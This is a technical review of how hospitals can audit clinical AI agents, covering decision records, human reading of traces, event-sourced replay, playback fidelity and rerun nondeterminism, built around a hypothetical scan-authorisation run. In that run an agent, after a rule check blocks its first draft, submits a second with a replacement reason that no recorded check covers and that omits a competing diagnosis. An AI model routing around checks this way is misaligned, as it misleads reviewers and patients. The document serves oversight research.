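*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes one decision record for clinicians, governance staff and incident reviewers. ClinGuard is a layer of software between an agent and a hospital's systems. It checks each proposed action against a frozen copy of the patient's data and a particular version of the rules, then approves the action, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person.

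In the paper's worked example, an agent proposes to send a referral to a nursing facility without a mandatory screening form. The decision record lists the event that started the process, a fingerprint of the patient data, each rule with its version and result, the facilities considered and the reasons for rejecting them, the missing form, and the person who has to sign. For the scan case, the list of rejected options would be especially useful because it would show the first draft's reason beside the second. The hospital would need to know who supplied the explanations, because any written by the agent are self-report.

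Wu and colleagues describe the record as readable by compliance, operations and clinical staff, but the printed example is a data file with codes such as "MISSING_PASRR_DOCUMENT". A clinician would probably want something closer to the claim-and-passage sheet. The software has a screen for operators, though, that shows tasks, evidence and blocked actions.

The tests covered ClinGuard's checks, not how well staff could read its records. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults planted in proposals based on synthetic patients, and 87.4% of 500 planted in proposals based on past hospital records. The researchers derived these faults from ClinGuard's own rules, so it may catch a smaller share of errors that arise naturally. None of the proposals in the load tests reached approval, partly because the patient records lacked required forms. A trial in live care is planned at Duke University.

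Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, present a concept without a prototype. In their design, an AI model answers a clinician's question only from a curated medical library, and every claim in the answer cites a guideline or study. The system logs the question, the sources and each update to the library, so an auditor can see which guideline was current when the question was asked. This would help with a dispute over whether the policy required four or six weeks of physiotherapy. It would help less with the claim of leg weakness, which needs a citation to the patient's chart because a medical library contains nothing about this patient.

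*MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) scores "clinical auditability" automatically. Its 342 tasks include 135 administrative ones, such as prior authorisations and appeals. The score averages how well the recorded fields let someone reconstruct the run's state, failures and recovery. It measures how complete the records are, not how easily staff can read them.

| Design | What its developers tried it on | Test with readers |
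|---|---|---|
| LEDGER (Kim and colleagues) | Two sessions of a coding agent | None |
| OSCAL extension (Cilla Ugarte and colleagues) | A credit-scoring model and a CT model | None |
| ClinGuard (Wu and colleagues) | Synthetic and past patient records with planted faults | None |
| Source-verified decision support (Alu and Oluwadare) | Nothing yet | None |
| VERA (Quériaux and colleagues) | Test results for language models | Ten bank employees, nine of them AI researchers |

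### How people read traces

In the VERA test, each of the ten employees answered six questions using the raw result files, then six similar questions using the dashboard. They answered 27 of 60 questions correctly with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, though with so few people this drop could be due to chance. Everyone used the files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

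The average does not show a drop in accuracy that matters for the compliance sheet. With the dashboard instead of the raw log, correct answers about how many results fell into each band, such as pass or fail, rose from one in ten to nine in ten. But correct answers about how many tests had actually run fell from seven in ten to three in ten. The raw log listed the tests line by line, whereas the dashboard combined them under each requirement. The drop was too small to rule out chance, but it is what one would expect if a tidy overview makes missing checks harder to notice. Quériaux and colleagues conclude that the overview and the full list should be one click apart.

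The test provides little evidence about compliance staff. Only one participant was outside a research role, and that person got one question in six right under both conditions and gave up on more than half of the questions.

Two other studies found that a better display helps people look things up. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, how long each part took and which files it produced. They were 93% accurate with a purpose-built interface and 80% accurate with a dashboard, and the purpose-built interface let them answer the questions about timing 59 seconds faster. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw a finished run as a workflow understood its process better than people who saw it as a chat.

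Knowing what the agent did is easier than judging whether it was right. In one run in *From Review to Reuse*, an agent read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but failed to use them to filter out old ones. A workflow that shows the step "read existing reviews" is accurate, but a reader could reasonably assume from it that the agent used what it read.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied that harder task in three experiments with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised a web-browsing agent. The trace listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. On a question about the savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant, ordering a pizza with two side dishes, believed a log that showed three items in the cart when the cart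 held two.

The second experiment compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary of the task's specification. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been "reasonable". The operations timeline is the right sheet for finding a delay, but a manager who sees a draft, a block, a new draft and an approval in sensible order may likewise conclude that the request was sound. The compliance and clinical sheets are probably safer for that judgment, since they begin with what has to be true.

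For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary between people), but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, too little to be meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display were. With 12 participants these figures are imprecise, but the pattern should worry anyone who plans to judge a new display by asking staff whether they like it.

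Doctors may react to citations in the same way. Alu and Oluwadare cite an evaluation of OpenEvidence, a tool that answers medical questions with references. Users said that seeing official guidelines increased their confidence, but this doesn't show that they caught more errors.

None of this shows how well a clinician would review the scan request. A clinician knows far more about examination notes than a technology worker knows about aquarium passes, but may have less time and no experience with traces. Busy readers also rarely read everything. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. The hospital should therefore assume staff will open one or two links per request, and put the doubtful items at the top.

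### Whether each profession should have its own view

Separate views save time by leaving out details a reader doesn't need, such as the strength grade of a patient's foot when the reader is a compliance officer. They also make it easier to meet the responsibility of limiting who can open the chart text.

Each profession might see a part of the record that is sound and miss the problems with the whole. In the scan run, the compliance officer sees that the nurse approved the text the hospital sent. The operations manager sees one block and a quick retry. The clinician sees a real finding of weakness and an open question about its cause. All three might miss that the nurse approved a replacement reason, that no recorded check covered it, and that the chart suggests another explanation. Together, these facts are a good reason to look at the request again, but each person could pass it on to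 the next after seeing only their own part.

Quériaux and colleagues compared a dashboard with raw files, not separate views with a shared one, so their results don't settle the matter. The better choice for the hospital is probably separate sheets with the same short header on each:

> Run 4417 has a send time of 11:04:33 and includes two drafts, which give different reasons for the scan. A rule check blocked draft 1. The record shows no check of draft 2. The cause of the weakness is an open clinical question.

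The header contains almost no chart text, so all three professions could see it. The compliance officer can also see from it that a clinical question is open. If a reviewer adds a finding to one sheet, the software should update the header on all of them.

The hospital should name one person to close the review after reading the findings from all three sheets. That person would also need permission to open any source entry, or a colleague who can open it for them, so that the decision doesn't rest only on three summaries.

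### Rules for AI-written summaries

If a model writes the headers and summaries, many readers may read nothing else. Half of the 16 spreadsheet users in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) would follow an AI's statistical recommendation over their own hunch.

Besides requiring every finding to cite its records, Ren and colleagues would have the model give each record's level in their ranking of evidence. A summary of the scan run could then read:

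> The rule check blocked draft 1 because it listed six weeks of physiotherapy and the chart listed four (E4a, E4b). Draft 2 gave leg weakness as the reason instead (E5). Entries E5 to E7 contain no check of draft 2. Nurse 117 approved draft 2 (E6), and the submission tool sent the same text (E7). All of these entries are internal records.

The third sentence reports that something is missing, so it has no single record to cite. Instead, it lists the entries the model searched so that a reviewer can repeat the search. Without this requirement, a model could fail to mention missing checks because there was nothing to cite.

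Ordinary software can check that each entry cited in such a summary exists, belongs to this run and contains the quoted time or fingerprint. It should reject any sentence that fails. These checks would catch an invented entry, but not the word "corrected" in place of "gave leg weakness as the reason instead", since both versions could cite E5. A person has to open the entry and compare it with the summary, so the link should lead to the exact passage, and reviewers should record which entries they opened before signing.

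Models are also less reliable at explaining a failure than at describing events. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by teams of agents, in which the best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Newer models may do better, but a summary should still present a claim such as "the error began at E4" as a suggestion and keep it separate from the recorded facts.

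Readers also need to know about the model that wrote the summary. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) found that people who act on AI-assisted audits wanted to know from the records what the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce its findings, and how the auditing agents worked. The hospital's summary should therefore give the model's name and version and list the entries it read and any it could not read. If the model had no access to the protected chart text, it could not have noticed the mention of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and readers could infer nothing from the summary's omission of it.

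The hospital can test all this before relying on it. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study did not trust a software test until she had recreated the failure it was meant to catch and seen the test fail. Ren and colleagues propose testing AI reviewers in a similar way, by planting known faults in old data. The hospital could take past runs, remove the entry for a check, change the date of an examination or swap two fingerprints, and give the altered runs to its compliance officers, managers and clinicians. Some would work from the summary and others from the sheets alone. The hospital should count the faults each group finds and ask how sure they are about the runs they pass, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that confidence can rise when accuracy barely changes.

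## Reconstructing a past run from saved responses

One rule on the compliance sheet remains undecidable because the record shows no check of the second draft, and rereading the entries won't settle whether the check ran. An engineer could learn more by rerunning the scaffold with the saved responses and seeing whether its code calls the check at that point.

### Reading, rebuilding and playback

A reviewer can read a saved run, rebuild the agent's state at some moment in it, or play it back.

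| Operation | What executes | A question it can answer about the scan run |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | Which text did the nurse approve? |
| Rebuilding the state | A program that applies the saved events in order | What did the agent have before it wrote the second draft? |
| Playback | The scaffold, with saved model and tool responses | Does the scaffold's code call the rule check on the second draft? |

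A reviewer needs only the saved files to read the record of a past run. *Springdrift* (2026) describes software for long-running agents that includes a separate tool for reading the logs without connecting to the running agent. The software also stores versions of the agent's whole state in Git, a version-control program, so an operator can restore any saved version.

A reviewer can't rely on a product's labels to tell which operation it performs. In NovaFabric, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes it, the mode called "mocked" is playback, while "exact" runs nothing and only reports whether a run had the fixed settings that exact repetition would need. LangChain's *Use time travel* describes a "replay" function in LangGraph, a library for building scaffolds, that repeats every step after a chosen point with new model calls and new requests to outside systems. In the terms used here, that is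 a live rerun, which could send the insurer a second request.

### What the agent knew just before the second draft

The usual way to rebuild a past state is event sourcing, in which software stores every change as an event and computes the current state from those events. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) explains it with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary tracker keeps only each ship's latest location, while an event-sourced tracker keeps every departure and arrival. To find where a ship was on a given date, the program starts from an empty state and applies the events up to that date.

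As a formula, *s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the *n*th event, *s*ₙ is the state after it, and *f* is the program that applies an event to a state. The same starting state and the same events always give the same result, provided that *f* uses nothing else. For the scan run, the program would stop after E4b:

| Event applied | What it adds to the agent's state |
|---|---|
| E1 | The request for a lower-back MRI |
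| E2 | Chart pages showing four weeks of physiotherapy, and the examination note of 14 March |
| E3 | Policy version 7, which requires six weeks of physiotherapy or a warning symptom |
| E4a | Draft 1, which gives six weeks |
| E4b | The block message: the draft gives six weeks, the chart gives four |

This partly answers the operations staff's question about the second draft. The agent already had the examination note, so it didn't have to invent the leg weakness. The note also mentioned Guillain-Barré syndrome, so the second draft didn't leave that out for lack of information. But the rebuilt state can't show why the agent turned to the weakness only after the block.

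The state contains two figures for physiotherapy, four weeks from the chart and six from the draft. A program that kept only the latest figure would keep the wrong one. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by labelling each entry as a fact, an assertion by the agent or a signal from an evaluator, and by not letting assertions change facts. Its program rebuilds a case from the starting state and the ordered log, without calling a model or reading from any outside system.

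Documents that people keep editing are harder to reconstruct. If the doctor added a sentence about the patient's reflexes to the note of 14 March after the run, a reviewer who opened the note today would assume that the agent had seen it. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) describes software that starts from the final version of each document, undoes every change made after the chosen time, and shows only what a given person had permission to see. A language model does part of this work, and its results can vary, so the software computes each earlier version once and stores it. These reconstructions are acceptable for the simulated workplaces in which the software tests agents, but for a patient's chart they would be poor evidence compared with a saved copy.

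The rebuilt state can also contain more than the model received if the scaffold had summarised older text before E5. To see what the model received, a reviewer needs the saved input for that call.

### How playback works

*The Log is the Agent* describes ActiveGraph, an agent system built on event sourcing. Its method would work like this on the scan run:

1. An engineer starts the scaffold with the saved request from E1.
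2. When the scaffold is about to call the model, the software computes a fingerprint of the whole request, including the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format.
3. If the log contains a request with the same fingerprint, the software returns the saved reply and contacts no model.
4. The software treats tool calls the same way, with a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments. At E7, the scaffold would get back the insurer's old receipt number, and nothing would leave the hospital.

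Because the fingerprint covers the whole request, changing one word in the hospital's instructions prevents a match. In strict mode, ActiveGraph compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. In permissive mode, according to the paper, it sends any unmatched request to the live model and makes the reply part of a new run. The software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead describes permissive mode as rebuilding the state without running the agent's code again. Strict mode is the better choice for a reviewer, because a new model call partway through would turn the rest of the playback into a live rerun.

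By default, NovaFabric also stops when a request has no saved response or when a saved response goes unused. The second check catches code that skips a call the original run made. An operator can override both checks. Some kinds of model call then go to the real provider, so a reviewer who receives a playback report should ask whether anyone used the override.

ActiveGraph's worked example is an investment review of three companies. The review produces 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and finishes in under thirty seconds because the software answers every call from saved responses that come with it. A second run produces an identical log. A reader can trace a statement in the resulting memo, such as a company's 28% revenue growth, back to the source document and the model request that produced it. The paper presents these figures as demonstrations of the mechanism, not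 as a benchmark. The paper does not test whether reviewers find more errors with such a log than with a written report.

### Four conditions for faithful playback

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) study failed runs by teams of agents. Their software plays back a run up to the step where it went wrong and then lets the agents continue live. They list four conditions that the played-back part must meet to be faithful, and the scan run could violate any of them.

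| Condition | How the scan run could break it |
|---|---|
| The task, starting state, code and settings are unchanged | The hospital has updated the scaffold since the run |
| Given the same inputs and responses, the surrounding software behaves the same way | The scaffold puts the chart pages in a random order |
| The record holds every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run | The scaffold read the chart and the policy at the same time, and nobody recorded which arrived first |
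| The software checks a request's position and content before returning a saved response | The software hands out saved responses in order, whatever the scaffold asks |

Keeping the code unchanged is the hardest condition to meet years later, because the hospital would have to preserve the old scaffold, its libraries, and a machine that can run them. Durable-execution engines, which record a workflow's steps so that it can resume after a crash, face the same problem. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that these engines require the code to reproduce the recorded sequence of commands. Edited code still replays if it produces the same sequence, but otherwise it causes an error unless a programmer has added a version marker.

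Random behaviour in the surrounding software is easy to overlook. ActiveGraph forbids agent code to read the clock or generate random numbers directly, but nothing enforces the rule while programmers write the code. A violation causes no trouble in the original run and is found only when somebody tries strict playback. The hospital should try strict playback on a few runs soon after they finish, while its engineers can still correct the recording.

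If the record is incomplete, playback may fail without warning. In Chronicle, the recording software by Chawla and Koul, developers mark each point where the agent's behaviour could vary. If they miss one, the call at that point runs live during playback, and Chronicle's checks don't detect this.

A simple list of saved responses does not meet the matching condition. Khatchadourian points out that such a list is no longer enough once the agent asks different questions, so the software needs a rule for unmatched calls. Chronicle uses an intermediate method that matches calls by name and order, so the third call with a given name gets the third response saved under that name. It stops if the number of calls changes, but it would not detect two differently named calls changing places, because the counts would stay the same.

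Faithful playback also restores only what the agent saw. Luan and colleagues note that returning a saved success message for a write does not recreate the written object in the outside system. The hospital wants this behaviour at E7. But if an engineer let the run continue live, and the next step asked a test copy of the insurer's system about the request, the test copy would have no record of it.

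Privacy measures can make playback impossible. An entry that holds only a fingerprint has no response to return, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges, so the scan run could no longer be played back once the hospital deleted the chart pages and drafts. Redacting the text before storage can break playback even before anything is deleted. The scaffold would receive a chart page with "[DATE]" in it and build a different request from the original. The fingerprints would then differ, unless the software had computed the saved fingerprint from redacted text and redacted the new request in the same way.

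The hospital also needs to save how its files are related. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were ordered by workflow stage and linked to each other, a language model acting as auditor found all the requested evidence, and all 44 decisions replayed correctly. When the same files were not organized this way, the auditor found 43.2% of the evidence, and none of the decisions replayed. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so a patient person might do better with the disorganized files.

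A program can look for some of these gaps in advance. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes one that does this without executing anything. It checks whether each recorded decision has six items that a replay under changed conditions would need, including the exact model version, the full input and the permissions in force.

### Playing back everything except one part

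Chronicle can also play back a run while some of its parts execute new code, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay.

The hospital could use the playback to test a stricter rule check. The saved model replies would supply both drafts, and only the new check would run live. If the check blocked the second draft for leaving out the possible Guillain-Barré syndrome, the engineer would know it would have caught this request. The playback would have to end there because the log contains no third draft. The engineer would need a live model to find out what the agent would have written next.

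Chawla and Koul tried this on six invented incidents. In one, a trading agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock mistook the dollar amount for a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. For each incident, they wrote a faulty tool, a repaired tool and a test. In all six cases, the faulty tool failed the test and the repaired one passed. For comparison, they also ran the tests using saved responses for every part, including the tool. Both versions then failed, because the repaired code never ran.

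They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the cut-point tests detected 51 of them. No test built from these recordings could have detected another 110, because they either affected code that the recorded input never reached or made no difference to the decision on that input. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. Still, one recording covers little, and a check that passed on the scan run might fail on a patient with five weeks of physiotherapy.

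The six agents each took three steps and used simulated models, so 20 identical playbacks in a row are unsurprising. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the incidents lack the loops and retries that motivated their work.

### What an exact match shows

Suppose an engineer replays the scan run with that morning's version of the scaffold, and every step matches the record. This shows that the scaffold code, given the saved responses, produces the recorded steps.

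That could settle whether the missing check ran. If the code goes from the second draft to the approval screen without calling the rule check, the check almost certainly never ran, and the compliance officer can change "undecidable" to "broken". If the code does call the check, strict playback stops there because the log has no such call. The original run probably called it too and the call wasn't logged, though an unrecorded timeout might also have made the scaffold skip the check.

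A match between the playback and the record doesn't show that the model would decide the same way again, because playback reuses the saved responses instead of calling the model. Luan and colleagues found that every played-back step in their 536 failed runs matched the record, but once the agents continued live, only 80.78% of attempts reproduced the original failure.

Playback also does not show that the decision was right. It returns the claim of leg weakness every time, whether or not the patient's leg is weak. A false approval plays back without error, just as a real one does, because the nurse's decision comes from outside the scaffold and the software can only return what the log contains. Playback offers some protection against tampering. If someone changed only "six weeks" to "four weeks" in the saved first draft, the next request to the model would contain the altered draft and no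 longer match the logged request. But playback would not detect the change if someone also altered the later entries consistently, so it cannot replace a hash chain with an outside copy.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and executed the agents' saved actions again in fresh copies of it. This reran the apps but made no new model calls. They accepted a run if the printed output, the database changes and the test's verdict all matched the original.

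With the original settings, as far as Liu and Lu could reconstruct them, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 passed. Most of the 29 rejections under the original settings were harmless. In 25 of them, the output first differed in the expiry details of a login token. Of those 25, 24 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original run, and one never finished. The other four rejected runs had matching outputs and verdicts but different rows in the phone app's database, so a reviewer who compared only outputs and verdicts would have accepted them.

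In another case, Liu and Lu replayed one run under both settings, and both copies passed every comparison, including a comparison of their database rows. They then sent the same password-reset request to each copy. The replies were identical, but the stored reset codes differed because the copies' random-number generators had reached different positions, which the comparisons had not checked.

A match is therefore evidence only about what the software compared, so a playback report should list those items. For the scan run, the list should include the text of both drafts, the block message, the order of the steps and the text that the scaffold passed to the submission tool. A mismatch may come from a token's expiry time or a scaffold update, so it is not by itself a sign that someone tampered with the record or that the agent misbehaved.

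### What playback costs, and who needs it

The three sheets for compliance, operations and the clinician would be a few kilobytes of text, and anyone could still open them in ten years. The files needed for a rebuilt state or a playback are larger, but their size depends more on the software than on what a reviewer can do with them.

In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) gave eight agent frameworks the same document-reading tasks and measured what each left on disk. One kept nothing, and the others kept between 0.32 and 5.10 MB per task. The smallest record, CrewAI's, did not preserve enough structure to reconstruct what the model had received at each step, but the OpenAI Agents SDK's record did, at only 0.33 MB. Much of the text in the larger records was repeated, because some frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step. Storing each piece of text only once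 made the records 4.8 to 32.7 times smaller and lost none of the history that the researchers checked.

The 36,000 requests that the hospital sends in six months would take about 12 GB at 0.33 MB per run, or about 184 GB at 5.10 MB. In a supply-chain system that Yu and colleagues measured, the median task left 715 KB, but one left 131 MB. An independent second record would add 1.08 to 2.78 times the size of the agent's own record, depending on how the software stores it, according to *Hearsay* (2026). Disk space is cheap, though, and the hospital will probably spend more on protecting the patients' text than on storing it.

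Recording adds almost no delay. Chronicle took a median of 23 microseconds to save each call and used at most 1.44 KB per call. Engineering the system is harder. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing*, a guide for software designers, warns that the approach constrains every later design decision, takes a lot of work to adopt or abandon, and isn't worth its complexity for most systems. Old events also have to remain readable after their format changes, and long histories need periodic snapshots so that a program doesn't have to start from the first event each time. ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so it would have to process every event in a million-event run.

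| | Static report | Rebuilt state | Playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hospital must keep | The report and the passages it cites | Every event, with the text of the inputs | The same, plus every response, the scaffold and its libraries |
| Who can use it | Any reader | Any reader, once a program has produced it | An engineer |
| What needs upkeep | Links to the sources | A program that reads old event formats | A machine on which the old scaffold still runs |

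The hospital can get most of the benefit of event sourcing without rebuilding its systems around it. Fowler notes that the current state can remain the official record, with the event log kept only for audit and special purposes. The drawback is that a change could then bypass the log, whereas in a fully event-sourced system every change has to begin as an event. For seven events and a handful of documents, a log beside the ordinary software is probably enough.

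Compliance officers seldom need playback. They can check whether the nurse approved the text that left the hospital by comparing E6 with E7, and running the scaffold again adds nothing to that. The clinician needs the rebuilt state, or at least the examination note as the agent received it. Playback is mainly for the engineers who maintain the scaffold, when they suspect a fault in the surrounding software or want to test a repair. Operations staff and compliance officers can ask the engineers for a playback when the code might have caused a gap in the record, as with the check of the second draft.

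An outside auditor can use playback to test whether the hospital's records are as complete as the hospital believes, by playing back a small sample of recent runs in strict mode. A failed playback in the first week does much less harm than discovering the gap during a patient's appeal.

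## What a live rerun adds, and how often it gives the same result

Unlike playback, a live rerun calls the model again, so the second draft may differ from the recorded one even if the hospital has restored the chart, the policy and the scaffold exactly. To interpret a difference, a reviewer needs to know how much an agent's behaviour varies when nothing has changed.

### Why the same request can give a different answer

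A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. This step is called sampling. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. With two possible tokens scoring 3 and 1, the first has a probability of 88% at *T* = 1 and 98% at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

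An engineer might therefore set the temperature to zero, or fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw. Not every provider allows this. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the temperature setting as removed from the October 2026 version of its interface, so a request that includes it fails. OpenAI's guidance from 2023 says that a fixed seed makes outputs "mostly" identical. They can still differ, partly because a seed controls only the sampling and not the arithmetic, which can also vary, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

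The arithmetic varies because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model's scores come from very long sums, which the chips split into parts. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits the sums. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying server load, and thus batch size, as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers.

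Usually the rounding makes no difference, because one token is well ahead. When two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time and then again under load. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). An agent makes many calls in a run, each building on the last, so it has more chances to diverge.

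The model itself may also have changed, even if its name is the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities returned. They found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced, or 0.86 per model per year, though none in the 19 models they tracked at OpenAI. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and two providers the researchers asked would not give details.

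Finally, the agent's tools may return different results, either because the chart or the policy has changed or because the agent asks a slightly different question. Saved copies solve only the first problem.

### What it costs to make a model repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes 50 trials in which one test prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and a single output in repeatable mode. Repeatable mode took about 34% longer on average, compared with 61.5% for the first version from Thinking Machines Lab. Gond and colleagues found that one request needing repeatable output could slow all the others on a server, cutting total speed by 56% when there were 11 requests. Their method checks only the requests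 that need repeatable output.

The slowdown from making calculations repeatable has since shrunk. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues measured repeatable calculations at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two common serving programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model of that name uses repeatable calculations with minimal loss of speed.

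Fixing the order in advance may not be necessary. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified software and got bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip type, software versions, division of work between chips and batch size were the same, except with a few routines for compressed models. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes during operation, and recording it takes one extra number per calculation step.

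All these methods require control of the servers that run the model. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model could use them, but one that calls a provider's model depends on what the provider offers.

If reruns were exactly repeatable, an auditor could give the model the saved input for E5 and check that it produces draft 7c20. A match would be good evidence that this model wrote this draft from this input, which playback can't provide. But to measure how often the model would write a bad draft, the engineer has to let the sampling vary, because exact reruns always produce the same draft.

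### How often agents repeat themselves

Reviewers seldom care about exact wording. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose choosing in advance which properties of a result matter to the next step, and treating two results as equivalent if they match on those properties. For the scan request, the properties might be the reason given, the chart passages cited and whether the draft mentions another possible cause. Two drafts that match on all three could then count as the same even if every sentence is worded differently.

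In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian compared decisions and tool calls in this way across 2,957 recorded agent runs on two synthetic tasks, each with 50 cases. In compliance triage, the agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate a transaction alert. In data operations, it had to repair, escalate or quarantine a faulty record. Models on local machines attempted each case eight times, and hosted models three times.

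The measure is case unanimity. A case counts as 1 if all its trials agree and 0 if any trial differs, and the score is the average over the cases. A score of 84% therefore means that every trial agreed on 84% of the cases, not that 84% of the trials agreed. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Trials per case | Same decision every time | Same tools in the same order every time |
|---|---|---|---|
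| Claude Sonnet 4, data operations | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, data operations | 3 | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, data operations | 8 | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 usually reached the same decision on the data task but seldom used the same sequence of tool calls. For a record with a negative price, it chose quarantine in all three runs but called the tool for escalating to a person in only one. GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern on the compliance task, where three cases had identical tool sequences but different decisions. A reviewer who compares only decisions, or only tool calls, will miss some of the differences between runs.

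The rows with three trials and those with eight are not directly comparable, because more trials give more chances to disagree. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* independent trials all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three trials and about 43% for eight. Under the same simple assumption, an agent whose trials all agree 84% of the time gives its main answer about 94% of the time if there are three trials, and about 98% if there are eight. GPT-OSS was therefore probably steadier than Claude Sonnet 4 on the data task, despite their equal scores.

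Two faults in the records affect these figures. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. The logs also list a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests never included a temperature. A hospital should save the settings its software sent, which may differ from the intended ones.

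The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, can no longer be tested in the same way because Anthropic retired them on 15 June 2026, and requests to them now fail. Anthropic preserves the models' weights (the numbers that define a model) and hopes to make old models available again at some point, but it promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a model. A hospital that wants to test its agent's model further has to do so before the model is retired.

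#### Newer measurements

In July 2026, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 50 cases per task. It reports the share of trials that match the most common result, so its figures can't be compared with the unanimity figures. With three trials, that share is at least one third even if every trial gives a different result.

| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
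|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

These models still reached consistent decisions in different ways. In one data case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order each time and always escalated, but it worded its search for earlier fixes in two ways. One search returned nothing, and the other returned an entry about 50 similar cases. In the scan case, an agent that searched the chart for "weak leg" instead of "weakness" might likewise miss the examination note.

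*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) offers some reassurance about such differences. Over 1,140 runs of six older models on simple office tasks, the choice and order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The inputs to the tools were less stable, at 0.69. The model and task pairings with the most stable tool order succeeded 90.2% of the time, and the least stable ones 61.2%. Variation in the inputs had no clear relation to success, but many of those variations were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice", and a changed input is more likely to affect the result of a patient chart search. In 60% of the comparisons that diverged, the first difference came in the first two steps, so an engineer comparing a rerun with the scan record should start with E2 and E3.

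Agreement between reruns is also a poor guide to whether a decision was right. Khatchadourian tested two AI gates, which decide whether a banking assistant may carry out an action, on 108 constructed situations with known correct verdicts. The more consistent gate's repeated verdicts agreed 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its usable answers were right. The other gate's verdicts agreed 93.1% of the time, and 82.6% of its usable answers were right. In 46 situations, the more consistent gate gave the same wrong verdict all three times. Similarly, if ten reruns of the scan request all left out the possible Guillain-Barré syndrome, the hospital would learn that the agent omits it consistently, but not that omitting it was right.

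### What only new runs can show

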